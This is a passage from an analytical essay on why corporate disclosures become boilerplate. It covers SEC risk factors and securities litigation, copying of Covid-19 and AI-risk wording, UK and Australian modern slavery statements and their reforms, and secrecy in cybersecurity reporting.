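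The same appeals court had revived a similar suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021. Alphabet had discovered a flaw that exposed private data on its social network, Google+, but stated in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Sixth Circuit took a different approach in a 2015 case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, reasoning that risk factors concern what may happen in future, so investors cannot tell from them whether a risk has already materialised.

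The safe harbour offers little help in these cases, because it protects statements about the future and the investors are complaining about what the company implied about the present. Each warning that something "could" happen may become misleading once it has happened, so someone should check before each filing whether it has. This gives the lawyer at the drinks company a reason to keep the list short or to describe real incidents.

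The lawyer can avoid such a suit more easily, however, by writing that the company "has experienced, and may in future experience," disruptions in supply. This wording removes the suggestion that nothing has happened, but any company with suppliers could use it because it gives no date, cause or cost. The suits therefore do more to discourage that misleading suggestion than to encourage informative disclosure. The stock exchange operator Nasdaq has asked the SEC to state in its rules that risk factors are only forward-looking, Bloomberg Government reports. Such a rule could reduce these suits, but it would also weaken one of the few legal penalties for leaving an outdated warning in place.

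### The 2020 reform

In 2020, the SEC tried to shorten and organise the risk factors section by requiring companies to disclose "material" risks, group them under headings, and add a summary if the discussion ran over 15 pages.

Reviews by Deloitte and USC found that the average risk factor section at S&P 500 companies kept growing, from just over 12 pages in 2020 to nearly 14 in 2024, a rise of roughly 15%. Atkins says some companies may have cut their risk factors to stay below the threshold for a required summary, but many more kept the long version and added a summary.

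These averages show that the reform failed to reverse the trend, but not what would have happened without the reform. Companies had new risks to describe in those years, including inflation and the war in Ukraine, and the section might have grown faster if the rules hadn't changed.

The drafter's incentives suggest why. The reform left the legal value of each warning unchanged, so a company that deleted one still gave up some protection. The summary added only a page or two of writing, and the average large company, whose risk section ran under 15 pages, did not need one. A generic risk still serves as a warning after the company moves it to the end. Replacing "most significant" with "material" may have encouraged companies to include more risks, since a risk can be material without being among the most significant. Courts also ask whether an omission was material, so a lawyer who is unsure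 how a judge would rule has good reason to leave the risk in.

The new headings and summary may still have helped readers find what they wanted. Page counts do not measure that.

### The proposals of 2026

In January 2026, SEC Chair Atkins opened the review of Regulation S-K and asked for comments by 13 April (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). In his February speech, he argued that the right reform depends on what risk factors are for.

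If risk factors exist to inform investors, Atkins suggested, common risks such as natural disasters, geopolitical conflict and changes in the law could go in a separate list maintained by either the SEC or the companies. A company could then refer to the list and use its own report for the risks particular to it. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, objected that when a risk is common, investors most need to know how exposed each company is and what it plans to do. The California pension fund CalPERS agreed with companies that boilerplate written for fear of lawsuits doesn't serve investors, but it opposed replacing company-specific disclosures with a shared list.

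A reference to the list would also have to protect companies in court as much as printing generic risks does, or they would keep printing them. The 1995 Act requires meaningful warnings, and a judge might regard a list written for every company as the boilerplate that Congress meant to exclude. Cautious lawyers would probably cite the list and keep their own paragraphs until courts ruled on the question.

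Atkins's other idea is based on the assumption that risk factors are mainly a legal defence. The SEC could declare that a company makes no material omission if it leaves out the effects of publicised events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* points out that courts could differ over which events meet that description. Suppose a new tariff affects most manufacturers slightly but would ruin one that imports all its steel. Depending on the wording, the rule might excuse that company from disclosing the danger, even though Norges Bank wants that information.

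The new safe harbour would not remove the advantage of listing generic risks either. It would lower the penalty for leaving them out, but companies could still list them to protect forecasts under the 1995 Act. Jenkins (2026), in *Disclosure Reform*, adds that the SEC can protect companies only from claims under securities law, and companies can also be sued over disclosure under other laws. He doubts that any comprehensive fix exists.

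Many investors disagree that companies need more protection. The New York City Comptroller's Office, which helps oversee the city's pension funds, told the SEC that "liability drives reliability", Bloomberg Government reports. Nelson and Pritchard's results partly support that view, because the companies most exposed to lawsuits revised their warnings most when disclosure was voluntary. But the court rulings suggest that the same pressure also encourages vagueness. Without other changes, preserving liability would leave that incentive in place, and reducing it might remove a reason to keep warnings current. Some companies proposed a page limit, which would at least force an additional generic paragraph to displace another.

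When Bloomberg Government reported on the comments in mid-April, the SEC was still considering Atkins's two ideas and had not proposed either as a rule. In May it made a different proposal, to stop requiring risk factors from smaller filers. Companies that the SEC classified as "smaller reporting companies" could already omit the section from their annual reports, and the proposal would extend that option to others.

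Nelson and Pritchard estimate that before 2005, when risk factors were voluntary, companies with little to fear from securities suits wrote only a few hundred words of them. They also estimate that smaller companies were less likely to be sued, so some of the newly exempt companies would probably return to short disclosures. Investors would lose generic text, but they might also lose some information, because under the mandate the length of even low-risk companies' disclosures was somewhat related to how volatile their shares later became. Smaller companies that face a serious threat of litigation would probably keep writing risk factors voluntarily, as similar companies did before 2005.

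## Copying between companies and from year to year

Companies' disclosures share wording mainly because drafters start from other companies' filings, and the wording stays the same for years because each new draft starts from the previous year's. Fear of lawsuits explains why companies keep generic warnings, but not why so many of them use the same words. Two airlines could each write a vague paragraph about fuel prices without sharing a sentence.

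### How a passage spreads

Suppose a new kind of risk appears, and a large company or its law firm writes the first published paragraph about it. The lawyer at the drinks company, who has to cover the same risk, could spend two weeks asking the purchasing and finance staff how it affects them, or adapt the published paragraph in an hour.

Adapting other companies' wording also looks safer to a lawyer than writing her own. If a judge finds her own version inadequate, her client will ask why she departed from what everyone else had written, whereas if the shared version fails, hundreds of companies have the same problem and nobody blames her in particular. Cazier and colleagues also found that SEC staff are slightly less likely to question wording that resembles that of industry peers. Each company that adopts the wording makes it look more normal to the next one. A year later the lawyer updates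 the dates and leaves the rest, because rewriting it would require someone to find out whether the facts had changed.

Lawyers who draft contracts describe similar habits in interviews. *The Form Knows Best* (2025), by Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati, draws on about 170 interviews about company mergers, loans and government bonds. According to a passage reprinted in Adams on Contract Drafting's *Lawyers Pay Attention to Caselaw Unless They Don't*, most of the lawyers followed earlier forms and did not regularly read court rulings and revise their drafting in response. Adams on Contract Drafting's *The Form Is Copy-and-Pasted, and So Is Everything Else* suggests that copying and pasting explains the results better than forms do. The distinction has some practical importance because a firm can assign someone to keep a form up to date, but nobody is responsible for a paragraph copied from one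 deal to the next. Lawyers who write SEC filings may behave differently, because investors can sue over what they write.

### Covid-19 risk factors

Copying between companies is usually hard to show, because most risk factors are old and nobody knows who wrote them first. Researchers had a starting date for Covid-19 risk factors, because no company had written about the disease before it appeared, though some had mentioned epidemics.

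Text about Covid-19 spread quickly through company filings. Cooley PubCo (2020) reports that 0.7% of companies had mentioned the virus by 31 January 2020, 22% by the end of February, 64% by the end of March and 99.6% by 29 May. Much of the text was generic from the start. *The Spread of Covid-19 Disclosure* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) reports that the most common form (59%) was a disclaimer attached to forecasts, which added the virus to a standard list of things that could go wrong. Intel's report for the quarter that ended on 28 March warned that the outbreak would probably slow the economy and could cause a global recession. This was reasonable, but any company could have said it, and investors already knew it.

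*Covid-19 Risk Factors* (2020) describes a law firm's survey of 75 filings by listed companies. Of these filings, 97% included risk factors about the pandemic, and by the second quarter the updates mostly covered the same few topics.

In *Covid-19 Risk Factors and Boilerplate Disclosure*, Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard used a range of measures to compare companies' initial disclosures with later ones. They covered the quarterly and annual reports of 3,000 companies from January 2020 to the end of 2023. In a passage that the law firm Allen Matkins reprints, they report "follow the leader" copying that produced a lot of boilerplate. Companies were then slow to revise the text even when their circumstances had changed.

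The slow revision is better evidence of copying than the early resemblance. In March 2020 nearly every company faced the same event and knew little about it, so their warnings would have been similar even without copying. By 2022 the pandemic had affected a cruise line and a software company very differently, and they would have described it differently if they had written independently. Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, in *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, found that Covid-19 was still one of the most common entries under the heading "general risk factors" in large companies' annual reports filed up to April 2024. The World Health Organization had declared the emergency over in May 2023.

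Choi and colleagues conclude that companies write company-specific disclosures only when they gain something beyond meeting the SEC's general requirements. Nelson and Pritchard's earlier results fit that explanation, since the companies most likely to be sued revised their risk factors the most when disclosing them was voluntary.

Mutual funds provide some evidence the other way. Smelcer, Tucker and Xia (2023) studied how funds described rising inflation, public health crises and severe weather. Across funds as a whole, the topics and language changed with events in predictable and statistically significant ways, and the researchers consider the changes meaningful. But a measure taken across all funds would also change if one fund wrote a new paragraph and the others copied it. The study is therefore good evidence that disclosures respond to events, but weaker evidence that they help an investor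 tell one fund from another.

### What changes in repeated text predict

If companies reuse their text by default, a change usually means that somebody decided the old wording was no longer adequate. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) tested whether such changes contain news. They scored how closely the quarterly and annual reports of American public companies from 1995 to 2014 resembled each company's earlier reports, using four measures including cosine similarity. They then calculated the return from buying shares in companies that had changed their reports little and betting against companies that had changed them a lot.

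The strategy earned up to 1.88% a month after adjusting for standard market risks, though LeCompte's *Beware Changes in Firm Financial Reporting Practices?* gives a range of 0.18% to 0.55% a month across the four measures, or roughly 2% to 7% a year. Changes to the risk factors, and to passages about lawsuits or the chief executive and finance chief, were especially informative. Changes also predicted bankruptcies and lower profits.

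Share prices did not react when the altered reports came out. They moved months later, when the same news reached investors through earnings announcements or other events. Cohen and colleagues infer that investors had overlooked the changes, although the companies had published them. Overlooking them was easy, because annual reports in 2014 were more than six times as long as in 1995, according to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*

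Stephen Brown and Jennifer Tucker had found signs of the same problem in 2011 in management's discussion and analysis, the part of the annual report where managers explain the year's results. They scored how much each company's text differed from the previous year's. Companies whose business had changed more edited the text more, and share prices moved more when companies published heavily edited reports. Over the decade they studied, however, the discussions grew longer, companies edited them less, and share prices reacted less to the edits.

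The two studies reach different conclusions about whether investors react at all when a report comes out. This may be partly because Brown and Tucker measured the size of price movements in either direction, whereas rises and falls can cancel out in an average. Investors may also have become less attentive over time, as Brown and Tucker's results suggest. Data that end in 2014 can't show whether investors still miss the changes now that cheap software can compare two filings in seconds.

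Despite the usual complaint about repetition, these results show that unchanged text can inform investors, since companies that left their reports alone did better afterwards. Unchanged text was informative only because companies did not rewrite their reports without a reason. If a regulator ordered every company to redraft its risk factors each year, the few important changes would be lost among thousands of trivial ones.

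Some of that noise already exists. Before each reporting season, law firms publish lists of recent developments for clients to consider adding, such as White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*. The firm advises companies to tailor the risks to their own circumstances, but when hundreds of companies work from the same few lists, their updates will tend to look alike too. The company-specific changes may take up very little room. Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape* describes a study that found that when companies reported a change in a risk, they often gave it a couple of words or a sentence among much vaguer text.

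### AI risk in annual reports

Companies are now describing another new risk, AI. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024, with most of the growth in the last two years.

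In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while 7% mentioned it in the description but not as a risk. Some of the 26% may have added a paragraph because their competitors had one, but others may have had good reason to, since a bank that uses no AI can still lose money to criminals who do. The researchers closely read 444 sentences from 50 companies and found that many disclosures were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) gives an example of boilerplate: "AI poses risks to our business that we continue to monitor."

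Large companies' risk factors may not match what their managers worry about. Kingsley and colleagues found that 273 of 434 companies in the S&P 500 discussed AI in the risk factors they filed between November 2023 and April 2024. Over 40% of the 434 said that AI added to their cybersecurity risk, but only 12, or about 3%, mentioned the risk of failing to attract and keep staff with AI skills. In a Deloitte survey early in 2024, 60% of finance chiefs called hiring people with generative AI skills extremely or very important. The gap is large, although the survey covered a different group of companies and a priority is not always a material risk.

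None of these studies traced sentences from one company to another, so the evidence of copying is weaker than for Covid-19. They do suggest that much of the text was generic from the start rather than becoming so over time. In February 2024, Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, asked companies to avoid boilerplate about AI. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Warns Companies Against ‘Boilerplate’ Disclosures on AI* (2024) reports that a senior SEC official repeated the request ten months later.

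### A model Item 1C written by machine

AI can also do the copying. Soon after companies filed their first Item 1C sections on cybersecurity, the law firm Mayer Brown fed a large sample of them to a generative AI system and published the model section it produced. The model section offers alternatives in brackets, so the drafter chooses, for example, whether to say that the company reviews its risks regularly, periodically or annually, and fills in a blank for the security chief's years of experience. Mayer Brown warns that the model section is no substitute for a disclosure tailored to the company.

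In the model, the drafter can choose the body in charge of oversight from a list that includes a "Classified Business and Security Committee". That name almost certainly came from a defence contractor, where investors could learn from it something unusual about how the company was run. A company without such a committee would be lying if it chose that option, but it could truthfully choose a bug bounty programme (payments to outsiders who report security flaws) or a monthly scorecard. As more companies choose the same true details, those details become less useful for telling the companies apart.

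The words outside the brackets have more influence because every user keeps them. The SEC's rule requires companies to describe their processes "if any" and to say whether cybersecurity risks have materially affected them. The model opens with "We have a", followed by a choice of names for the security programme, and later states that past incidents "have not" had a material effect. It has no wording for a company that has no programme or has suffered serious harm, so that company's drafter would have to depart from the model where investors most need the information.

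Before language models, a lawyer might have read three or four competitors' filings and combined them. A model can combine hundreds in a few minutes, so the typical wording of the first year may become standard sooner. A model could just as easily draft a specific account from a company's internal records, but someone would still have to approve publishing it, and the company would have the same reasons for caution.

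### The case for copying

Lawyers can reasonably defend this copying. *Plagiarism Pedagogy* (2021) argues that they have a duty to their clients but no duty to be original. Drafting new text when a document that has worked before could be reused wastes the client's money and creates unnecessary risk. Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that shared terms also help readers compare companies.

Writing 30 risk factors from scratch every year would be expensive, and most of the new sentences would be no better than the old ones. Legal testing justifies less of the copying than it seems to, because it applies only to warnings that reuse court-approved wording, as Fusion-io's did. Companies copied one another's Covid-19 warnings within weeks, and Mayer Brown built its model from the first filings under a new rule. No court had ruled on either text, so the drafters' only reassurance was that other companies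 were using it.

Investors can compare companies only when each reports its own facts in common terms. An investor can compare two drinks companies if one says that 70% of its bottles come from its largest supplier and the other says 20%, but not if both say only that they depend on "a limited number of suppliers". Allen Matkins has proposed that the SEC publish standard risk factors, such as natural disasters, and require companies to cite them instead of printing their own versions. Companies could then add only the risks particular to them, such as a factory on an earthquake fault. This is stricter than Atkins's idea of a shared list, because a cautious company could not also print its own version of the standard text.

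### A required list of changes

A regulator could let companies repeat their text but require them to list each change since the last report and give a reason for it. The drinks company's higher estimate of the loss from a furnace shutdown barely affected its similarity score, but with this rule the change would appear on the first page. The list would also include the reason for the increase, which software cannot find by comparing two filings. If Cohen and colleagues are right that investors overlook informative changes, this is the most direct remedy.

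American companies already work under a limited rule of this kind. Their quarterly report, Form 10-Q, must disclose any material changes to the risk factors in the last annual report, and companies often conclude there have been none (LexBlog, 2020). In early 2020 they could hardly claim that, and they updated their risk factors quickly. Much of what they added was generic, so a duty to report changes can produce prompt but uninformative updates.

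A list of changes would not improve a disclosure that was uninformative in its first year or copied from a competitor. The reasons given for changes could also become boilerplate ("updated to reflect developments in our business"). Companies might edit less if they had to justify every edit in public, and investors would then lose some of the changes that Cohen and colleagues found informative. Limiting the duty to substantive changes would reduce that risk, but the company would decide which changes are substantive.

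The hardest case is a company whose circumstances have changed but whose text has not, because its list would be blank. A regulator could require the company to confirm that someone had checked the unchanged passages and found them still accurate. Many companies would sign without much thought, but the confirmation would be a definite statement about the present, which a court could test against what the company knew. Alphabet's statement that its risk factors had not materially changed exposed it to a lawsuit in this way.

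## Open-ended requirements in the UK Modern Slavery Act

American companies write long, general lists of risk factors because they fear being sued for leaving something out. British companies face almost no legal threat over their modern slavery statements, yet most of those are general too, so liability can't be the only cause of boilerplate. A more likely cause in the British case is the wording of the law, which requires companies to publish a statement but lets them decide nearly all of its content.

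### What section 54 requires

Section 54 came into force on 29 October 2015. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Modern Slavery Act 2015 section 54 guide*, the £36 million threshold applies to worldwide turnover. A foreign group with a small British branch may therefore have to report.

*Modern Slavery Act 2015, Section 54* (2015) requires the yearly statement either to describe the steps the organisation took against slavery and human trafficking or to state that it took none.

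The statement "may include" information on six topics:

- the organisation's structure, business and supply chains
- its policies on slavery and trafficking
- its due diligence, meaning the checks it makes on its own operations and its suppliers
- where the risks lie and how it manages them
- how effective its actions are, measured by whatever performance indicators it thinks appropriate
- staff training

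According to the official notes to *Modern Slavery Act 2015, Section 54*, the Act prescribes no other content and requires no action beyond preparing the statement.

The Act's formal requirements are much firmer. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it from its homepage. A company without a website must send a copy within 30 days to anyone who asks in writing.

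The only sanction is a court injunction, and a company that defies it could face an unlimited fine, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act*. But no minister has ever sought an injunction, as a parliamentary committee found and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reports in *Amendments to the Modern Slavery Act 2015*. Even if a minister did, the court could order only what section 54 requires, and a few bland sentences would probably satisfy that section.

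Hsin and Pietropaoli explain in *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act* that the statements were meant to let consumers and campaign groups hold big businesses to account. Lawmakers were not relying on the courts to do this. Consumers and campaign groups need statements they can check or compare, but section 54 doesn't ensure that they get any.

### Complying while saying almost nothing

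Suppose the drinks company buys cane sugar from abroad. It could publish any of these statements, all invented:

> We took no steps during the year to ensure that slavery and human trafficking were not taking place in our business or supply chains.

> We have zero tolerance of slavery. During the year we reminded staff of our values and continued to expect all suppliers to obey the law.

> We traced 60% of our sugar to five mills. Auditors interviewed 340 cane cutters there and found that 22 had paid fees to get their jobs. The mills have repaid 14 of them. We do not know who cuts the cane for the other 40%.

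All three statements probably comply if they are true and the company observes the formalities. The first is embarrassing but definite. The second looks better but is less informative, because readers can't tell from it whether the company has checked any suppliers. The third costs money to produce and gives journalists something to report. A company gets no legal reward for choosing the third, so without outside pressure it will tend to choose the second.

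An independent review of the Act recommended abolishing companies' option to report that they have taken no steps. Weir, Trautrims and Smyth (2024) support that recommendation in *Agriculture and Modern Slavery Act Reporting*. On its own, however, the change might make statements less informative, because a company that would have admitted doing nothing could easily write two sentences about its values instead.

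### What companies published

The largest review, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021), covers more than 16,000 statements from 2015 to 2020, which the campaign group collected itself. It found persistent non-compliance by 40% of companies. It also found general statements that did not address the risks specific to a company's industry or the regions where it operated, and attributes this to the lack of mandatory topics.

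That explanation is plausible, but the review can't establish it. The Act neither required companies to cover specific topics nor imposed penalties, so a study of this one regime can't separate the effects of these two omissions. The group was also arguing for a tougher law that would make companies liable for failing to prevent abuses.

*Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK* (Young and Gad, 2022) examines fewer statements in more detail. Young and Gad, of Lancaster University, carried out the study for the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees British corporate reporting, and the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner. They assessed the latest statements and annual reports, as of June 2021, of 100 London-listed companies ranging from very large to fairly small. Analysts rated 90 aspects of the reporting as absent or immaterial, moderate, or comprehensive.

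Twelve of the 100 companies had no statement. Only 36% of the statements were clear and easy to read, and the very long ones often contained boilerplate. Forty-six percent of the companies described their policies informatively, and 42% gave a comprehensive account of slavery concerns in their structure and supply chains. Fewer companies reported what they had found or achieved. Although most said they assessed the risks, only 28% disclosed a plan of action based on them. A quarter gave results for their performance indicators, and 12% confirmed that they had used the indicators to make decisions.

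The chief executive or chair signed 80% of the statements, and another board member signed a further 12%. Signing may have brought the subject to directors' attention, but it evidently did not make the text specific. A director takes little risk in signing a statement that contains hardly any factual claims.

Suppliers to the government had an extra reason to report well, since their customer had written the law. Between June 2019 and April 2020, two researchers graded 95 such suppliers against a framework from the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies and campaign groups. The framework has 42 criteria and three levels, the lowest of which represents basic conformity with the government's guidance. Most suppliers reached the lowest level on structure and policies, but more than 30% fell short of it on each of the other four topics. Only 31 reached it for their existing performance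 indicators. Only Vodafone scored above that level on most topics.

The selection probably made the suppliers' reporting look better than it was, because the researchers began with 130 suppliers and kept only the 95 whose statements they could readily find. The grades are somewhat rough, because each researcher graded a separate batch, and the two batches' grades differed on due diligence and training, where many statements were borderline. But that roughness would hardly explain such low results on performance indicators.

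### Facts that nobody has collected

The suppliers' results suggest that disclosures also become boilerplate because companies lack the information to be specific, a cause that matters less for risk factors. A company can describe its policies from what it already knows, but to describe conditions on a sugar plantation, it has to identify the plantation and send people there. Of the 95 suppliers, 93 reported neither having mapped their supply chains nor any plan to do so.

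Managers may not know much about their company's exposure to modern slavery, whereas the usual theory of disclosure assumes that they know more than they publish. A company that never looks can truthfully report that it has found nothing. The defence contractor Babcock described its exposure to modern slavery as low and said that it had identified no cases in 2018/19. A reader can't interpret that statement without knowing how hard the company had looked.

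Precise figures can still leave out the risk to workers. The accounting firm PwC named four types of purchase where it saw the most risk, including food and staff uniforms, and noted that together they made up less than 6% of its procurement. That figure measures PwC's spending, but someone making its uniforms could be working under duress however small the order.

The computer company Hewlett Packard gave more useful detail. It reported that eight suppliers showed indicators of modern slavery, including charging workers recruitment fees, and that one of them had also withheld passports. Readers can tell from this that the company inspected suppliers and what it found. Companies hesitate to publish such findings because a hurried reader might think worse of them than of a competitor that inspected no suppliers.

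Cost explains only part of the problem. Weir and colleagues found no correlation between a farming company's turnover and the quality of its statement, and the only company to earn full marks for measuring its effectiveness was smaller than the median. Young and Gad found that the largest listed companies disclosed significantly more than others, but size made much less difference among the rest, and the smallest companies described their structure better than the middle group did. They suggest that leadership and corporate culture may matter too.

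### Low from the start

The best evidence on whether the quality of statements fell over time comes from Weir and colleagues, mainly at the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab, who checked every UK-registered agricultural company above the turnover threshold in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021. Farming is a useful test because the risk of modern slavery is real. The sector depends on seasonal workers, some of whom have reported paying fees to get work.

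The graders gave each statement up to five points on each of the six suggested topics. For effectiveness, a general remark about training numbers or complaints earned one point, and detailed indicators with figures earned five.

| Topic | Average in 2019 | Average in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and supply chains | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Policies | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Due diligence | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Risk assessment | 2.0 | 1.8 |
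| Effectiveness | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Training | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Total out of 30 | 11.8 | 11.9 |

The total rose so little that one company gaining four points could account for it, since about 40 companies had a statement in the last round. Scores improved most on policies, the topic on which a company can write more without learning anything new about its suppliers.

The average stayed flat even though companies enter and leave the group as their turnover changes. Half of the companies that published for the first time in 2021 scored four or five on policies, and Weir and colleagues think these newcomers may have learned from existing examples. But 12% of companies had changed nothing of value in their statements except the dates, and companies rarely revised weak descriptions of their supply chains. One low-scoring statement read, "We strive to ensure that we, and our supply chain, act in compliance."

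The share of companies with a statement rose from 51% in 2017 to 89% in 2019, then fell to 80%. Full compliance, which also requires board approval, a signature and a visible link, rose from 19% of companies to 41% between 2017 and 2019. Weir and colleagues put it at 45% in 2021, but that seems to be the share of published statements that met the formal conditions. Multiplying 45% by the 80% of companies that had a statement gives 36% of all companies. The same calculation reproduces their earlier figures.

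Young and Gad found slightly more progress. On most topics, their 100 companies disclosed more than the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre had found in 2018 among the 100 largest listed companies, even though the later sample included smaller companies, which usually disclose less. However, different people graded the two samples, and a single comparison of different samples is weaker evidence than repeated checks on one industry.

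Risk factors were probably somewhat informative at first and became less so, but modern slavery statements seem to have been poor from early on and to have improved a little, mainly on the topics that are easiest to write about. Effectiveness was already the weakest topic in 2017, one year into reporting. The repeated text therefore preserves a low standard that already existed.

### Required topics in Australia

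Australia's Modern Slavery Act of 2018 requires larger companies to cover topics that section 54 only suggests. They must describe their structure, operations and supply chains, the risks of modern slavery in them, what they have done to assess and address those risks, and how they judge whether their actions work. But the law lets companies decide what to say about each topic, and the government's guidance isn't binding.

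The drinks company's two sentences about its values would fail in Australia because they leave out most of the required subjects. The company could easily fix this. On effectiveness, for instance, it could add, "Senior management regularly reviews our approach to ensure that it remains appropriate." A company has to write something under each required heading, but it can use sentences like this, which would fit any company in the country.

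In a 2023 statutory review, John McMillan, a former Commonwealth Ombudsman, found no hard evidence that the Australian Act had yet brought meaningful change for people in modern slavery. He recommended penalties and a duty to carry out due diligence. His finding concerns workers' lives more than the quality of the statements, and it came after companies had published only a few rounds of them. The required topics may still have made Australian statements more informative than British ones.

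In 2026 the Australian government announced a plan to make it a crime for large companies to fail to prevent modern slavery in their supply chains, unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps, according to Mondaq's *Modern Slavery Act*. This suggests that the government no longer thinks required reporting is enough. But the United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that do too little to stop imports made with forced labour, so Australia would have had a reason to act even if companies' statements had been excellent.

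Comparisons of environmental reporting across countries give reason for caution about requiring specific content. Researchers found that French companies treated their detailed legal requirements as more binding than Canadian companies treated their looser ones, yet the French reports still lacked substance. An earlier comparison found better reports in the UK, where the law required little, than in Spain, where it required more. The researchers credited British guidance that companies regarded as legitimate. Voluntary guidance can sometimes work, then, but the guidance on modern slavery had not led to better reports by 2021.

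Weir and colleagues compare section 54 with the UK's pay gap rules, which since 2017 have required companies with more than 250 staff to report set figures on the gap between men's and women's pay. About 87% did so by the first deadline, while only 19% of agricultural companies fully complied with section 54 more than a year after it took effect. The required figures don't explain the whole difference, because the pay rules also came with a government list of the companies covered, a single public database, an agency in charge and the threat of fines. Reporting was also easier because employers already held the payroll data.

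On this evidence, requiring companies to cover specific topics probably improves coverage. This has some value because readers can see which companies have nothing to report on a subject instead of guessing why they left it out. The text under each heading becomes more informative only if the company has gathered the facts and has a reason to publish them.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, rewrote its guidance on the statements in 2025. Mondaq suggests that the new version may have made companies treat reporting slightly more as risk management, but the legal requirements remained easy to fulfil. All the gradings above cover statements published before the rewrite, so they can't show whether it helped.

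The Straits Times' *Britain’s House of Commons passes controversial immigration Bill* reports that the Commons passed the Immigration and Asylum Bill, which would amend the Act, by 290 votes to 94 on 17 November 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords. Besides making the six topics compulsory and adding fines, the bill as introduced in June would set a deadline for statements of six months after the end of the financial year and extend the duty to public authorities. Ministers could also require companies to submit their statements to a central register, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *What reforms to the Modern Slavery Act mean for organisations*. Companies can currently choose whether to use the government's register, so requiring submission would make statements easier to find and compare.

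The model is "comply or explain". A company doesn't need to have a training programme, for example, but if it has none it must say so and give a reason. This is better than just abolishing the option to report no steps, because companies must admit each topic on which they have done nothing. The drinks company would have to state that it doesn't measure its effectiveness, which it was able to conceal with its sentence about values.

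The reasons could still become boilerplate, such as "we consider our supply chain to be low risk". The agricultural scores give a rough idea of how little might change. In 2021, 46% of those statements earned no points for effectiveness. If each of those companies wrote just enough to earn one point, every statement would cover the topic, but the average score would rise only from 0.8 to about 1.3 out of 5.

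One clause would do more to make companies seek out information. According to Mondaq's *Reform Of UK Modern Slavery Act's Supply Chain Reporting Regime*, companies would have to report on the training available to staff in their supply chains, as far as that information is "reasonably available". The clause's effect would depend largely on whether a company that had never asked its suppliers could claim that the information wasn't available.

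The government's cost estimate implies that it expects companies to do little new investigation. The Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Impact Assessment* (2026) predicts one-off costs while companies learn the new rules, and low continuing costs for uploading statements. Tracing sugar to its growers would cost far more. The Home Office says the policy depends on consistent and comparable reporting. Required headings would make statements easier to compare, but readers would still learn little if the answers were vague.

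In *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill*, the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) welcomes the compulsory topics and the new fines. It also expects companies to publish more, but thinks the quality of the content is unlikely to improve significantly. The fines would give companies a reason to cover every topic, but they would encourage substantive answers only if the enforcer were willing to treat vague ones as a failure to comply.

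The government has since accepted part of this criticism. In a statement to Parliament on 4 November, the business secretary described the existing framework as "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures". In *Responsible Business Conduct*, Reynolds (2026) promised a separate law that would require the largest businesses to identify, assess and address the risks of labour exploitation and other human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. It would apply to British businesses with a global turnover above £350 million and to foreign businesses with a UK turnover above that amount.

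A duty to investigate suppliers would address the gap that compulsory topics leave, because companies would have findings they could report, though they would still have reasons to describe them vaguely. British companies with turnovers between £36 million and £350 million, probably including most of the farming businesses that the Rights Lab graded, would have to report but would have no new duty to investigate.

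## Secrecy and security in cybersecurity disclosures

British companies that write vaguely about forced labour have often not collected the facts, but a company that is vague about its computer security may know the facts and have a good reason to withhold them, since attackers can also read annual reports.

### Reasons for the same vague sentence

Suppose the drinks company writes, "We use industry-standard measures to protect our systems." It may have left out details for security, because it worries that an attacker who knew which product monitors its network could practise getting round it. It may be protecting a commercial secret, such as fraud detection that it built for online orders and doesn't want competitors to copy. Or it may be hiding a weakness from investors, such as a network that nobody watches at weekends. Readers can't tell from the sentence which reason applies.

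Fear of attackers gives even well-protected companies a reason to write vaguely, which weakens the pressure that readers can normally put on a vague company. Suppose 20 of 100 companies are badly protected, and all 20 write vaguely. If only 10 of the 80 well-protected companies do the same, two-thirds of the vague companies are badly protected. Investors would be right to suspect them, and the well-protected ones would have a reason to be specific. If fear of attackers makes 60 of the 80 write vaguely, only a quarter of the vague companies are badly protected. Investors then have much less reason for suspicion, and the badly protected companies can hide among the rest.

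The security argument, however, justifies less secrecy than companies may claim. Product names, network layouts and the time a company takes to install updates could all help an attacker. But an attacker would probably gain little from learning which board committee oversees security, how often it meets, or whether an outside firm tested the defences last year, and Item 1C is mostly about matters of that kind. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, supported the proposed disclosures about risk management, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures*. Its security objection was to making companies report breaches they had not yet contained.

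An unrepaired weakness is the hardest case. If half of the drinks company's systems lack two-step login, that information is useful to both investors and attackers. The company would have reason to stay silent whether it wanted to protect its systems or hide the problem from investors, at least until it had fixed the problem. After that, there is little security reason for silence, so a company that still won't discuss old weaknesses probably has some other motive.

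### From guidance to a rule

Few companies mentioned cyber risks before the SEC's 2011 guidance, and those that did usually faced a real threat. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite research in which these disclosures helped predict later breaches. After 2011 many more companies added a warning, and the link between warnings and later breaches weakened.

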